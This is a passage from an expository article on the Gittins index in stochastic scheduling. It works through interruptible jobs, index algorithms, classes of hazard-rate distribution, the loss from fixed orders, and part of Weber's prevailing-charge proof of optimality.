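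Both kinds of job can also be ranked on a common scale by comparing them with constant pay. At β = 0.8, with a reward of 6 on completion, A has the same priority as a job that pays a steady 1.31 an hour, and B has the same priority as one that pays 1.04. At β = 0.99, the figures are 1.20 for A and 1.48 for B, close to the undiscounted ratios of 1.2 and 1.5. Weber uses a comparison with steady pay to define the Gittins index in general, where the worker may also choose when to stop working on the job.

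## What is the Gittins index of a job that can be interrupted?

If the worker can pause a job and resume it later, they should spend one hour on A, switch to B if A is unfinished, and return to A at the end. This policy has an expected cost of 72, compared with 78 for the fixed order with B first and 84 for the one with A first. The Gittins index leads to this policy because it rates each job by the best stretch of work available on it now, which may be shorter than the whole job.

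### The definition

Take a job of weight w and random duration X that is unfinished at age a. Its Gittins index is

G(a) = w · sup P(X ≤ b | X > a) / E[min(X, b) − a | X > a],

where the supremum (in effect, the maximum) is over all later ages b.

The worker plans to stop when the job reaches age b if it is still unfinished. The numerator is the chance that the job finishes by then, so multiplying it by w gives the expected reward. The denominator is the expected time the worker spends, which is usually less than b − a because the job may finish early. For a new job A with b = 9, this expected time is 5 hours.

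With no limit on b, the worker always finishes the job, and the ratio is the weight divided by the expected remaining time. As b approaches a, the ratio approaches the weight times the hazard rate. Aalto and colleagues note that the index is at least as large as both of these values, and it can be larger than both. If the worker can't interrupt the job, the index is the first value, which is the reward per expected time from the earlier section.

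### The index of A and B

| Job and age | Best age to stop | Chance of finishing | Expected time | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, new | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| A, unfinished at age 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.75 |
| B, new | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| B, age 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first hour of work on a new job A has an even chance of earning 6, an average of 3 an hour. Working on A until it is finished would earn an average of only 1.2 an hour. A's index is therefore 3, and B's is 1.5, so the worker starts with A. If A isn't finished after the first hour, its index drops to 0.75 and the worker switches to B. B's index then rises to 2, 3 and 6 as its remaining time shrinks, so the worker stays with B until it is done.

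If A is short, the jobs finish at hours 1 and 5, for a cost of 36. If A is long, B finishes at hour 5 and A at hour 13, for a cost of 108. The average cost is 72. Someone who knew A's duration in advance would average 69, so the option to interrupt closes two thirds of the gap between the best fixed order and the best order with advance knowledge.

No non-anticipating policy does better for these two jobs. The expected cost is 6 × (expected time of the first completion + 9). A worker who finishes B before giving A a full hour gets the first completion at hour 4 or later. A worker who first spends s hours on B and then completes A's first hour has an even chance of a completion at hour 1 + s, and otherwise waits until at least hour 5. The expected time is then at least (6 + s)/2, which is at least 3. In both cases the expected cost is at least 6 × (3 + 9) = 72. A later section proves that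 serving the job with the highest index is optimal in general.

Compared with doing B first, spending a trial hour on A delays B by an hour, which costs 6. Half the time, it also lets A finish at hour 1 instead of hour 5, which saves 24. If A's chance of being short were p, the trial would be worthwhile when 24p exceeded 6, or when p was above 25 per cent. Without interruptions, A should go first only if its mean duration, 9 − 8p hours, is below four hours, which requires p to be above 62.5 per cent. When p is between 25 and 62.5 per cent, A should therefore go first only if it can be interrupted.

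### How long to work before reconsidering

The worker continues the job until it reaches the maximising b, then compares the jobs again. Aalto and colleagues call the time from a to b the optimum quantum of service. They use an earlier result that the index never falls below its starting value during this quantum.

To see why, take any age c between a and b. The ratio for the whole stretch is an average of the ratios before and after c, weighted by the expected time spent in each part. The first part's ratio can't exceed the index at a, because stopping at c was one of the options, so the second part's ratio must be at least the index at a. The index at c is at least as high as the second part's ratio. Since the other jobs' indices don't change while they wait, a job that was the best choice at age a remains the best choice until age b.

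If several values of b are equally good, the worker can take the largest, and the index is then strictly lower at the end of the quantum than at the start. For some distributions the best quantum has zero length. The index then equals the weight times the hazard rate, and the worker has to compare the jobs continuously.

This gives a simple way to carry out the policy. Moseley, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gittins for Stochastic Scheduling*, describe a known version for equal weights:

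1. For each job, find the best quantum from age zero, then the best one from the age where that quantum ends, and so on until the job must be finished.
2. Put the quanta of all the jobs in one list, in decreasing order of their ratios.
3. Work through the list, leaving a quantum early if its job finishes, and skipping any that belong to finished jobs.

For A and B the list is A's first hour (3), B's four hours (1.5) and A's last eight hours (0.75). The optimal policy is therefore still a fixed list, but of pieces of jobs rather than whole jobs. The jobs' actual durations determine only which pieces the worker skips or cuts short.

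The expected cost also follows from the list. A always runs for one hour, and half the time it must then wait four hours for B and run for another eight, so its expected completion time is 1 + ½ × 12 = 7 hours. B always finishes at hour 5. Each job has a weight of 6, so the expected cost is 6 × 7 + 6 × 5 = 72.

### Other rewards, other information, and discounting

In general a worker may observe more than a job's age, and a job may pay before it is finished. The planned stopping age then becomes a stopping rule, which tells the worker when to stop on the basis of what they have seen so far. If τ is the time at which the rule stops, the index is

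G = sup E[reward earned before stopping] / E[τ],

over all rules that do at least some work. When the worker sees only whether the job has finished, a stopping rule amounts to a choice of b, and this is the earlier definition.

With discounting, the time in the denominator is discounted too. If Rₜ is the reward at the end of hour t, the index is

G = sup E[βR₁ + β²R₂ + … + β^τ·R_τ] / E[β + β² + … + β^τ].

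*The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński, 2026) describes this ratio as the largest discounted average reward that any stopping time can achieve. It is the equivalent steady pay from the previous section.

A new job A has an index of 3 at every β, because β cancels in the calculation for its first hour. A new B has an index of 1.5 without discounting and less with it, such as 1.04 at β = 0.8. If A is unfinished after an hour, it is certain to need another eight, so it then ranks below a new B with the same reward at every β. The worker should therefore always start with A and switch to B if A isn't finished after an hour, whereas without interruptions the better order changed at β = 0.878. At β = 0.8, this policy has an expected discounted reward of 4.53, compared with 3.95 for finishing A first and 3.61 for finishing B first.

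### The fixed alternative

The index is also a break-even price. Suppose the worker pays γ for each hour of work on a job, receives w on finishing it, and may quit at any time. The index is the value of γ at which starting the job and refusing it are equally good. A stopping rule is profitable on average if its expected reward exceeds γ times its expected duration, so a profitable rule exists exactly when some rule's ratio of expected reward to expected duration is above γ.

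For A, the best expected profit is the largest of

- 0, from refusing the job,
- 3 − γ, from quitting after one hour if it is unfinished,
- 6 − 5γ, from finishing it whatever happens.

At a charge of 2 per hour, the worker should try A for one hour, for an expected profit of 1, and quit if it is unfinished, because the other eight hours would cost 16 for a reward of 6. The expected profit from the trial hour falls to zero at a charge of 3, which is A's index when new. After an unsuccessful hour, A's index is 0.75, the charge at which quitting and continuing until the job is finished are equally good.

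Scully and Terenin base their general definition on a similar comparison between an uncertain option and a certain one. Suppose the worker wants to finish either A or a second job, whichever can be done sooner, and the second job is certain to take m hours. Doing the second job takes m hours. Trying A for an hour, then switching if it isn't finished, takes 1 + m/2 hours on average, if m is less than eight. The two times are equal at m = 2, so a new A has the same priority as an equally valuable job that is certain to take two hours. B is certain to take four hours, and A after an unsuccessful hour is equivalent to a job that takes eight. Dividing the weight of 6 by these times gives an index of 3 for a new A, 1.5 for B and 0.75 for A after an unsuccessful hour.

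There is only one point of indifference. Scully and Terenin use how the value of the choice depends on the alternative to show that if stopping is right for some alternative, it is also right for any better one.

With discounting, the certain alternative can be a lump sum that the worker may collect at any moment by giving up all further work. At β = 0.8, the lump sum that makes the worker indifferent is 12 for A and 4.16 for B. Without interruptions, the index was 5.26 for A and 4.16 for B, so allowing them raises A's index and leaves B's unchanged.

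### An algorithm for a discrete distribution

If a job has n possible durations, comparing every pair of ages would take about n²/2 steps. Scully, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling and Exact Response Time Analysis for Multistage Jobs*, give a method whose running time is proportional to n once the durations are in order:

1. Write the possible durations as x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, and set x₀ = 0.
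2. For each k, compute Pₖ = P(X ≤ xₖ) and Eₖ = E[min(X, xₖ)]. Both start at zero, and Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + (1 − Pₖ₋₁)(xₖ − xₖ₋₁).
3. The index at age xₖ is w times the largest value of (Pₘ − Pₖ)/(Eₘ − Eₖ) over all m > k. To find these maxima, go backwards from k = n − 1 and keep a stack of later ages, with the nearest on top. At first it holds only xₙ.
4. Compare the ratio from xₖ to the top age xᵢ with the best ratio already found from xᵢ onwards. If the ratio from xᵢ is at least as high, remove xᵢ and repeat this step with the next age on the stack. Otherwise xᵢ is the best age to stop. The last age, xₙ, has nothing after it and always stays.
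5. Put xₖ on top of the stack and go on to k − 1.

The algorithm removes xᵢ because a worker who reached it would have an even better stretch ahead, and so shouldn't plan to stop there. Each age enters the stack once and leaves it at most once, so the running time is proportional to n. Between two possible durations, the job can't finish and its index only rises, so the worker needs no further values.

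Job C has weight 6 and lasts 2 hours with probability 0.2, 3 hours with probability 0.4 and 13 hours with probability 0.4.

| Age | P | E | Index | Best age to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.29 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 13 |
| 13 | 1 | 6.8 | – | – |

At age 0, the algorithm first tries stopping at age 2, which gives 6 × 0.2/2 = 0.6. The index at age 2 is higher, at 3, so the algorithm removes that age and tries age 3, which gives 6 × 0.6/2.8, or about 1.29. The index at age 3 is lower, at 0.6, so the search ends. If all three jobs are waiting, the order is A for one hour, B for four, C for three, the rest of A, and then the rest of C.

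### General Markov chains and continuous states

The algorithm is fast because a job's age can only increase until the job finishes. In a general Markov chain, the state can move to any of n states, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. For a long time, the best methods for such chains needed about (2/3)n³ arithmetic operations.

Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, found the first algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than n³. It finds the indices one at a time, from the lowest to the highest. Each step changes one row of a matrix, and a standard formula updates the quantities that depend on its inverse without solving the whole system again. These updates together take about n³ operations. The faster version recomputes the full inverse after every n^γ steps, using fast matrix multiplication,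 which shortens the chains of updates in between. The exponent of its running time is the larger of

2 + γ and 1 − γ + ω(γ),

where n^ω(γ) is the time needed to multiply an n × n matrix by an n × n^γ matrix. With the best multiplication methods of 2022, the total was n^2.5286. Since ω(γ) can't be below 2, this approach can't get below n^2.5.

It can now reach that limit. Uznański (2026) used OpenAI's Codex to prove that ω(½) = 2 in *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products*, a note that extends the recent breakthrough in multiplying square matrices. Setting γ = ½ makes both exponents above equal to 2.5, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of n.

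The improvement is theoretical, because the multiplication methods behind the 2022 exponent are too slow for matrices of any realistic size. But recomputing the inverse a few times also saves time with ordinary software. On a laptop, for random problems with 15,000 states, Gast and colleagues used it to cut the time to compute the Whittle index from 685 to 403 seconds. The Whittle index generalises the Gittins index to projects that may change even while nobody is working on them.

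The index is harder to compute when a job's state has several continuous components. If the state is only the job's age, the worker has one number b to optimise at each age. With several continuous components, the worker must decide whether to stop at each combination of their values, and usually has to approximate the answer. Finding the index also means solving this stopping problem for many values of the fixed alternative. Scully and Terenin consider computing the index for continuous-state chains a significant open problem. Some special cases do have formulas. For one class of continuous random processes, *Continuous-time multi-armed bandits under random intervention times* (2026) expresses the index as a ratio of two quantities that a computer can evaluate by numerical integration.

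### Jobs with observable stages

A repairer first diagnoses a fault and then fixes it, and knows when the diagnosis is complete. Scully and colleagues call this a multistage job. Its state is the current stage and the time already spent on that stage. A stopping rule needs a stopping age for every stage, so a direct search would have to optimise all these ages together.

We can compute the index by working backwards with a profit function. Suppose each hour of work costs 1 and finishing the job earns a prize r. Let V(r) be the highest expected profit when the worker may quit at any time. The smallest prize that makes the job worth starting equals the expected hours worked divided by the probability of finishing, under the stopping rule that minimizes this ratio. The index is w divided by this prize.

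If stage K follows stage J, then

V(r) = V_J(V_K(r)).

The inner function is the profit the worker can expect on reaching K, and this profit is the prize for finishing J. The indices alone can't be combined this way, because the calculation for J needs K's profit at prizes above the break-even point. If the next stage is random, the worker averages the profit functions of the possible next stages.

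Suppose a job of weight 6 has one stage that lasts as long as A and another that lasts as long as B. The profit functions are

- V_A(r) = max(0, r/2 − 1, r − 5),
- V_B(r) = max(0, r − 4).

If the A stage comes first, the job is worth starting when V_B(r) exceeds 2, which means r exceeds 6, so its index is 6/6 = 1. If the B stage comes first, V_A(r) must exceed 4, so r must exceed 9 and the index is 6/9, or about 0.67. The total duration is 5 or 13 hours with equal chance in either order. The index is higher with A first because the worker can give up after an hour if that stage has not finished, rather than spending four hours on B before learning anything. Scully and colleagues prove that moving a stage of fixed length from the start of a job to the end never lowers the job's index.

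The worker must be able to see the stages to benefit from this. If the worker couldn't tell when the A stage had ended, they would learn nothing from an hour of work, and the index would be 0.67 in either order.

In a repair example from Scully and colleagues, a one-hour diagnosis leads to a 4-hour repair with probability 2/3 or a 12-hour repair otherwise. A worker who continues only with the easy repairs spends an average of 1 + (2/3) × 4 hours for a 2/3 chance of finishing, or 5.5 hours per completion. A worker who ignores the diagnosis and considers only the job's total age needs at least 7.5 hours per completion. For a queue in which such jobs keep arriving, Scully and colleagues calculated that using the stages reduces the average response time by 17 per cent at moderate load and 28 per cent at high load, compared with an index based on total age alone.

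When the sequence of stages is fixed and each stage has finitely many possible durations, their algorithm takes time proportional to n log n, where n is the total number of possible durations across all stages.

### Who discovered it

Several people developed such indices separately in the early 1970s. According to Moseley and colleagues, Chazan and Konheim had already found necessary and sufficient conditions for a policy to be optimal. Kenneth Sevcik then gave an intuitive way to construct an optimal policy for interruptible jobs. His rule is to serve the job with the smallest "rank", the reciprocal of the Gittins index.

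G. P. Klimov studied a queue with several classes of jobs, in which a job that finishes service may return at once as a job of another class. Each visit is in effect a stage that the worker can't interrupt. Serving the classes in order of an index is optimal for this queue too.

John Gittins and David Jones started from the design of experiments. They studied the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds and learns about a machine only by playing it. Gittins obtained the result for jobs as a by-product, since a waiting job is like a machine that nobody plays. Many had thought the bandit problem hopeless. Scully and Terenin repeat the statistician Peter Whittle's story of an eminent colleague who, when asked how he would react to news of a solution, replied that the problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved". Gideon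 Weiss later connected Sevcik's method to the Gittins index.

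## When does the index reduce to a simple sorting rule?

To find a job's index, the worker searches over every age b at which they might stop. The search is unnecessary if the best b is always at the same end of the range. If it is always best to plan to finish the job, the index is the weight divided by the expected remaining time. If it is always best to plan only an instant of work, the index is the job's immediate reward rate, which is the weight times the hazard rate. The shape of the duration's distribution determines which rule applies, if either does.

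### The index as an average of hazard rates

Write S(t) for P(X > t), the chance that the job lasts beyond age t. The density of X is h(t)S(t), so the ratio of expected reward to expected time between ages a and b is

w · ∫ₐᵇ h(t)S(t) dt / ∫ₐᵇ S(t) dt.

This is w times the average hazard rate between a and b, with each age weighted by the chance that the job reaches it. The index is the highest such value over all stretches of work that start now.

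As b approaches a, the average approaches the current hazard rate, so the ratio approaches w·h(a). As b goes to infinity, the integral in the numerator approaches S(a) and the one in the denominator approaches S(a)·m(a), where m(a) is the expected remaining time at age a. The ratio therefore approaches w/m(a).

If a job's hazard rate only falls with age, a longer stretch can only lower the average, so the best stretch has zero length. If it only rises, a longer stretch can only raise the average, so the worker should plan to finish the job. For other jobs, the best stopping age may lie in between. Job C from the previous section has an index of 1.29, with a best stopping age of 3. Neither simple rule gives this index, because the job's immediate reward rate is zero and its reward per expected time is 0.88.

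The same two rates determine whether the expected remaining time is growing or shrinking. Differentiating m(a) gives

m′(a) = h(a)·m(a) − 1.

The −1 accounts for the work just done. The other term accounts for the fact that the job could have finished in that instant but didn't, which makes long durations more likely. The expected remaining time therefore shrinks exactly when h(a) is below 1/m(a). This result is a lemma in Aalto, Ayesta and Righter's *On the Gittins index in the M/G/1 queue*.

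### Five classes of distribution

| Class | Definition | Example | Index at age a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | h is the same at every age | Exponential | w·h = w/E[X] |
| Increasing hazard rate | h never falls | Uniform between 0 and 2 hours | w/m(a) |
| Decreasing mean residual life | m never rises | Hazard rate 0.2 in the first hour, 0.1 in the second, 1 afterwards | w/m(a) |
| New better than used in expectation (NBUE) | m never exceeds E[X] | 3 or 5 hours, with equal chance | w/E[X] when new, and never less later |
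| Decreasing hazard rate | h never rises | Exponential with an unknown rate | w·h(a) |

The names come from reliability theory, where a new component is "better" than a used one if it is expected to last longer. For jobs, a shorter remaining time is better.

From the top of the table down to NBUE, each class includes the one above it. A constant hazard rate also counts as decreasing, and for exponential jobs every stretch of work has the same ratio. Interrupting an exponential job neither helps nor hurts if the worker switches to another job with an equal index.

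The uniform job shows how much the two simple rules can differ. At age a, it has an expected remaining time of (2 − a)/2 hours and a hazard rate of 1/(2 − a), so its immediate reward rate is always half its index. Job B is a more extreme case because it can't finish before its fourth hour. A worker who sorted by immediate reward rate would start B only when no other job had any chance of finishing soon.

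In the third row, the hazard rate falls after the first hour, but the expected remaining time still shrinks, from 2.43 hours at the start to 1.86 after one hour and 1 after two. In the fourth row, the expected remaining time starts at 4 hours and falls to 1 just before age 3. If the job doesn't finish at age 3, its expected remaining time jumps to 2 hours. This increase means the job doesn't have decreasing mean residual life, but it is NBUE because 2 is still less than 4.

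### Jobs that the worker should never interrupt

For an NBUE job, the best plan is always to finish. To prove this, split the expected duration at any age b:

E[X] = E[min(X, b)] + S(b)·m(b).

NBUE means that m(b) is at most E[X], so

E[min(X, b)] ≥ E[X] − S(b)·E[X] = E[X]·P(X ≤ b).

Rearranging and multiplying by the weight gives

w·P(X ≤ b)/E[min(X, b)] ≤ w/E[X].

The left side is the ratio for stopping at b, and the right side is the ratio for finishing. No stopping age does better than finishing, so the index of a new job is w/E[X]. At any later age a, finishing is still one of the options, so

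G(a) ≥ w/m(a) ≥ w/E[X],

and the index never falls below its starting value.

Now suppose that all the jobs are NBUE. The worker starts the one with the highest w/E[X]. While it runs, its index stays at or above that level and the others don't change, so no other job overtakes it. When it finishes, the same reasoning applies to the jobs that are left. The index policy is therefore the fixed order by reward per expected time, and this order is optimal even though the worker is free to interrupt. (This uses the optimality of the index policy, which the next section proves.)

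If a job has decreasing mean residual life, the same calculation works from any age a, not just zero, so its index is always w/m(a) and only rises with age. This matters when some jobs have already received work before the worker first sees them, because the worker then needs the correct index for each job at its current age.

According to Megow and Vredeveld (2014), in *A Tight 2-Approximation for Preemptive Stochastic Scheduling*, Rothkopf had already shown that when hazard rates are increasing, no finite number of interruptions can improve on a policy without any. NBUE is a much weaker condition that allows the hazard rate to go up and down. Aalto and colleagues plot an example in which the hazard rate at age x is 0.2·(1 + 0.2x + 0.4 sin x). This rate falls during part of every cycle, but finishing the jobs one at a time is still the best policy for a batch of them.

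The proof also works in reverse, so stopping a new job at age b has a better ratio than finishing it exactly when m(b) exceeds E[X]. The worker can therefore tell whether a job might be worth interrupting by checking whether its expected remaining time ever exceeds its original mean. Job A might be, because its expected remaining time rises from 5 hours to 8 if it is unfinished after an hour. If A instead took 1 or y hours with equal chance, its expected remaining time after an unsuccessful hour would be y − 1 and its original mean would be (1 + y)/2, so interrupting it would make sense only if y were above 3. Such a job with y equal to 3 should run to the end once it has begun.

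The squared coefficient of variation can't replace this test. It is at most 1 for every NBUE job, but some jobs with a value below 1 are not NBUE. Job A has a value of 0.64, and interrupting it still reduces the expected cost from 78 to 72.

Even if only some of the jobs are NBUE, the worker never has a reason to interrupt one of them after starting it, though the worker may interrupt the other jobs. In the optimal policy for A and B, the worker interrupts A to work on B but never interrupts B.

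### When the immediate reward rate is the index

If a job's hazard rate never rises with age, its average over later ages can't exceed its current value. The index is therefore w·h(a), and the worker should always serve the job with the highest immediate reward rate. Aalto and colleagues also prove the converse for jobs with the same distribution, that if the index never rises with age, it equals the hazard rate, so the hazard rate never rises either.

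A falling hazard rate often means that the worker is learning what kind of job they have. Consider two jobs of weight 1:

- The mixed job is exponential with a rate of either 2 or 0.2 per hour. The two rates are equally likely, and the worker can't observe which one applies.
- The plain job is exponential with a rate of 0.5 per hour.

The mixed job takes ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 5 = 2.75 hours on average and the plain job takes 2, so sorting by reward per expected time puts the plain job first. But before any work is done, the mixed job's index is its initial hazard rate, ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.2 = 1.1. This is higher than the plain job's index of 0.5, so the worker should start with the mixed job.

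As time passes without a result, the fast rate becomes less likely. By Bayes' rule, its probability after a hours is

q(a) = e^(−2a) / (e^(−2a) + e^(−0.2a)) = 1/(1 + e^(1.8a)),

and the hazard rate is 0.2 + 1.8q(a). This reaches 0.5 when q(a) has fallen from 1/2 to 1/6, which happens when e^(1.8a) = 5, or a = 0.89 hours. The worker should then switch to the plain job, finish it, and return to the mixed job. Avrachenkov, Ayesta and Osipova, in *Conditional sojourn time of optimal scheduling policy in a multi-class single-server queue*, give a general formula for this switching age.

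| Policy | Expected sum of completion times |
|---|---|
| Finish the mixed job, then the plain job | 7.50 |
| Finish the plain job, then the mixed job | 6.75 |
| Follow the index | 6.37 |
| Know the mixed job's rate in advance | 6.00 |

The mixed job has almost exactly a 50% chance of finishing before the switch. Being able to interrupt is worth about half as much as being told the rate at the start.

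In *On Preemption and Learning in Stochastic Scheduling* (2022), Merlis, Richard and colleagues found a similar effect with several types of job. If the worker doesn't know how long each type tends to take, and the types differ widely, algorithms that can interrupt jobs may greatly outperform those that can't. This advantage doesn't arise in their model when the worker knows the types' durations from the start.

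SERPT, the rule of always serving the job with the shortest expected remaining time, does no better here than a fixed order. It starts with the plain job, because 2 is less than 2.75, and has an expected cost of 6.75. According to Megow and Vredeveld's survey of earlier work, Weber proved SERPT optimal for jobs with equal weights and monotone hazard rates. That can't hold for every mixture of such jobs, because both hazard rates in this example are monotone and SERPT is not optimal.

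Serving the job with the shortest expected remaining processing time (SERPT) is optimal if all the jobs share one distribution with a decreasing hazard rate. The youngest job then has both the highest hazard rate and the shortest expected remaining time, so SERPT and the Gittins index agree. They also agree on which of two kinds of job to serve first if one kind always has a higher hazard rate than the other, whatever the jobs' ages.

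### Why equal jobs share the server

Suppose two identical jobs have a strictly decreasing hazard rate and have received equal amounts of work. If the worker serves one for a moment, its index falls below the other's, so the worker should switch. After a moment on the second job, the worker should switch back for the same reason. *Queuing for Inference* uses this argument to show that the Gittins rule requires interrupting a job after any amount of work, however small. In the limit, the two jobs run side by side, each at half speed.

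For two copies of the mixed job, the gain is easy to calculate. As with A and B, the policy affects only the time of the first completion, since the last comes after 5.5 hours on average in any case. If the worker finishes one copy before starting the other, the first completion comes after 2.75 hours on average. If the copies share the server, it comes at twice the shorter of the two durations, which averages

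2∫₀^∞ S(t)² dt = 1.83 hours.

Sharing reduces the expected total from 8.25 to 7.33. It makes no difference for two identical exponential jobs, and it raises the total for jobs like B. Two copies of B would finish at hours 4 and 8 if run one after the other, but both would finish at hour 8 if they shared.

Jobs with different distributions can share the server too, though not necessarily equally. Avrachenkov and colleagues work this out for Pareto durations, which have a hazard rate of the form c/(x + b) at age x. Take two jobs of weight 1 with hazard rates 3/(x + 1) and 2/(x + 1). The first job runs alone for half an hour, until its hazard rate falls to 2, the same as the other job's. From then until one of them finishes, the first job must get 60 per cent of the server's time and the other 40 per cent to keep their hazard rates equal. Under SERPT, the second job would not start until the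 first had run for an hour, because only then do their expected remaining times become equal.

Sharing is optimal under stricter conditions than finishing jobs one at a time. Finishing jobs one at a time is optimal if the expected remaining time never exceeds the original mean, a property called new better than used in expectation (NBUE). Sharing may not be optimal even if the expected remaining time always grows, because the hazard rate may still rise for a while and make a short uninterrupted stretch worthwhile. Aalto and colleagues proved that, in a queue where jobs from a single distribution keep arriving, serving the job that has received the least service is optimal if and only if the hazard rate is decreasing, and serving jobs in order of arrival is optimal if and only if the distribution is NBUE.

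### Jobs that belong to none of the classes

Many distributions have a hazard rate that falls and then rises, or the reverse. For a batch of identical new jobs with a continuous hazard rate, Aalto and colleagues showed that the optimal policy still has a simple form, as long as the hazard rate changes direction only finitely often in any finite interval. The worker alternates between running the jobs one at a time, each until it finishes or reaches a certain age, and dividing their time among all the remaining jobs until those jobs reach the next age threshold.

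If the hazard rate rises and then falls, for example, the worker gives each job one uninterrupted stretch and then divides time among the unfinished jobs. The stretch lasts at least until the hazard rate peaks, and usually longer, because just after the peak the hazard rate is still above its average so far.

An example with the opposite shape comes from the same researchers' work on queues. Durations follow a Pareto distribution cut off at 20 hours. The hazard rate falls until age 11.1 hours and then rises, since the job must finish by hour 20. The index, however, stops falling at age 7.7 hours, when the expected remaining time reaches its maximum of about 3.6 hours. From then on, planning to finish the job is better than planning an instant of work, even though the hazard rate keeps falling for more than three hours. A worker with a batch of these jobs should divide their time among them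 until age 7.7 hours and then finish the remaining jobs one by one.

### How much a fixed order can lose

For A and B, the best fixed order is 8 per cent worse than the optimum. With more jobs and rarer, longer delays, the loss has no upper limit.

Take n identical jobs of weight 1. Each takes one hour, except that with probability 1/n² it takes n³ hours. The mean duration is about n + 1 hours, almost all of it from the rare long case. Since the jobs are identical, every fixed order has the same expected cost:

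E[X] · n(n + 1)/2 ≈ n³/2.

The index of a new job is 1 − 1/n², from an hour's trial. If the hour ends without a result, the index drops to 1/(n³ − 1). The optimal policy is therefore to give every job one hour and then finish any long jobs. Its expected cost has two main parts:

- The short jobs finish at hours 1, 2, …, n, for a total of about n²/2.
- The expected number of long jobs is n · 1/n² = 1/n, and each takes about n³ hours, which adds about n². The chance of two or more long jobs is too small to matter.

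The total is about 3n²/2, so a fixed order costs about n/3 times the optimum.

| Number of jobs | Fixed order | Index policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 604 | 160 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 510,000 | 15,100 | 33.8 |
| 1,000 | 501 million | 1.5 million | 333.8 |

The two policies usually do the same thing. With 100 jobs, there is a 99 per cent chance that none is long, and then both policies finish one job an hour. They differ only in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, when a fixed order may leave dozens of jobs waiting a million hours for a single long one. A few dozen simulated runs would probably show no difference between the policies.

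Moseley and colleagues use a similar batch, in which the long duration is n² hours and has probability 1/n. One long job is then typical rather than rare, and the same calculation gives a ratio of about n/4.

With equal weights, the expected total completion time of the best fixed order is at most (n + 1)/2 times the optimum. In a random order, each job waits on average for half of the others, so the expected total is (n + 1)/2 times the sum of the mean durations, and the best fixed order does at least as well. No policy can bring the expected total below the sum of the mean durations, because each job takes at least its own duration to finish. The ratio can come close to this bound. If the long duration in the example is n⁴ hours instead of n³, the ratio rises to about n/2. For 100 jobs it is 50.0, and the bound is 50.5.

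SERPT avoids this loss. During a job's first hour, its expected remaining time falls from about n + 1 hours to about n, so SERPT keeps working on it. If the job is still unfinished after that hour, its expected remaining time jumps to n³ − 1 hours, and SERPT moves on to a new job, as the index policy does. A simple rule that responds to a job's age can therefore do far better than any fixed order. For queues, researchers have proved bounds on how much some of these rules lose.

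## Why is it optimal to serve the job with the highest index?

The Gittins index theorem shows that serving the job with the highest index is optimal, even though each job's index depends on that job alone. This isn't obvious, because an hour spent on one job delays all the others. In one intuitive proof, the worker pays an hourly fee set so that every job is a fair bet.

### The theorem

We can model each job as a Markov chain. When the worker serves a chain for one step, the chain yields a reward that depends on its current state and moves to a random next state. Job A's state is its age until it finishes, after which its state no longer changes and it yields no reward. The n chains move independently. At each step the worker serves exactly one chain, and the others stay in their current states.

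In Scully and Terenin's statement of the theorem, if one of two technical conditions holds, then a policy is optimal if and only if it always serves a chain with the highest current index.

- With discounting, β is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. The worker maximises the expected total discounted reward.
- Without discounting, each chain reaches a terminal state in finite time with probability one if the worker keeps serving it, and the absolute values of its rewards up to then have a finite expected sum. The process ends when any chain reaches a terminal state, and the worker maximises the expected total reward up to that point.

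The worker may break ties in any way. We can reduce the discounted case to the undiscounted one by treating β as the probability that the whole process survives each step, as in the first section.

Dynamic programming can in principle solve such problems without any theorem, by computing the value of every combination of states. But ten jobs with 20 states each have about 10 trillion combinations. The index requires only 200 numbers, one for each state of each job.

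A tutorial by Weber lists 21 papers or groups of papers from 1979 to 2003 that reprove or recast the theorem. *Four proofs of Gittins’ multiarmed bandit theorem* (Frostig and Weiss, 2016) compares Gittins' original exchange argument with three later approaches, including the two below.

### The proof by prevailing charges

*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives a proof that doesn't involve exchanging jobs. In this proof, the worker pays an hourly fee to work on a single job and may quit at any time. The fee equals the job's index, which is the break-even price from the earlier section on the index.

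As work proceeds, the job may reach a state whose index is below the fee, and the worker would then quit. At that point, we lower the fee to the new index, which makes continuing a fair bet. We never raise the fee, even if the index goes up. The fee for any hour, called the prevailing charge, is therefore the lowest index the job has had so far.

The lecture notes *Algorithms and Uncertainty* give an example with β = ½ and no randomness. A job pays 1, 10, 1, 1 and 0 in successive hours. Its indices are 4, 10, 1, 1 and 0, so the fees are 4, 4, 1, 1 and 0. Over the first two hours the worker earns ½ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 3 and pays ½ × 4 + ¼ × 4 = 3. A worker who quits after the first hour has paid 2 and earned 0.5.

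The proof has four steps.

1. No stopping rule makes a profit on one job. Divide the work into phases, each of which ends when the index first drops below the current fee. Within a phase the fee is constant and equal to the index at the start, so by the definition of the index no way of stopping has a positive expected profit. Working to the end of the phase breaks even exactly, because the best response to a fixed fee is to continue while the index is at or above it and quit when the index is below it. Quitting mid-phase, when the index is above the fee, loses money on average.

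2. Pausing a job doesn't help either. If the worker has spent d hours on other jobs before a given hour of work on this one, the profit from that hour counts for β^d times as much as it would have without the pauses. This factor never rises as the job proceeds. It is the same as if the worker had quit the job for good with probability 1 − β during each hour spent elsewhere. A rule with random quitting is a mixture of ordinary stopping rules, none of which makes a profit. Adding up over all the jobs, the expected reward under any policy is at most the expected fees.

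3. No policy collects more in fees than one that always serves the job with the highest fee. Suppose each job's whole course is already fixed, though the worker can't see it. Each job then has a fixed list of fees, and the policy determines only how to interleave the lists. Since no list ever rises, taking the highest available fee each hour makes Fₜ, the total of the first t fees, as large as possible for every t. This also maximises the discounted total, because

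   βf₁ + β²f₂ + β³f₃ + … = (1 − β)(βF₁ + β²F₂ + β³F₃ + …),

   where fₜ is the fee in hour t.

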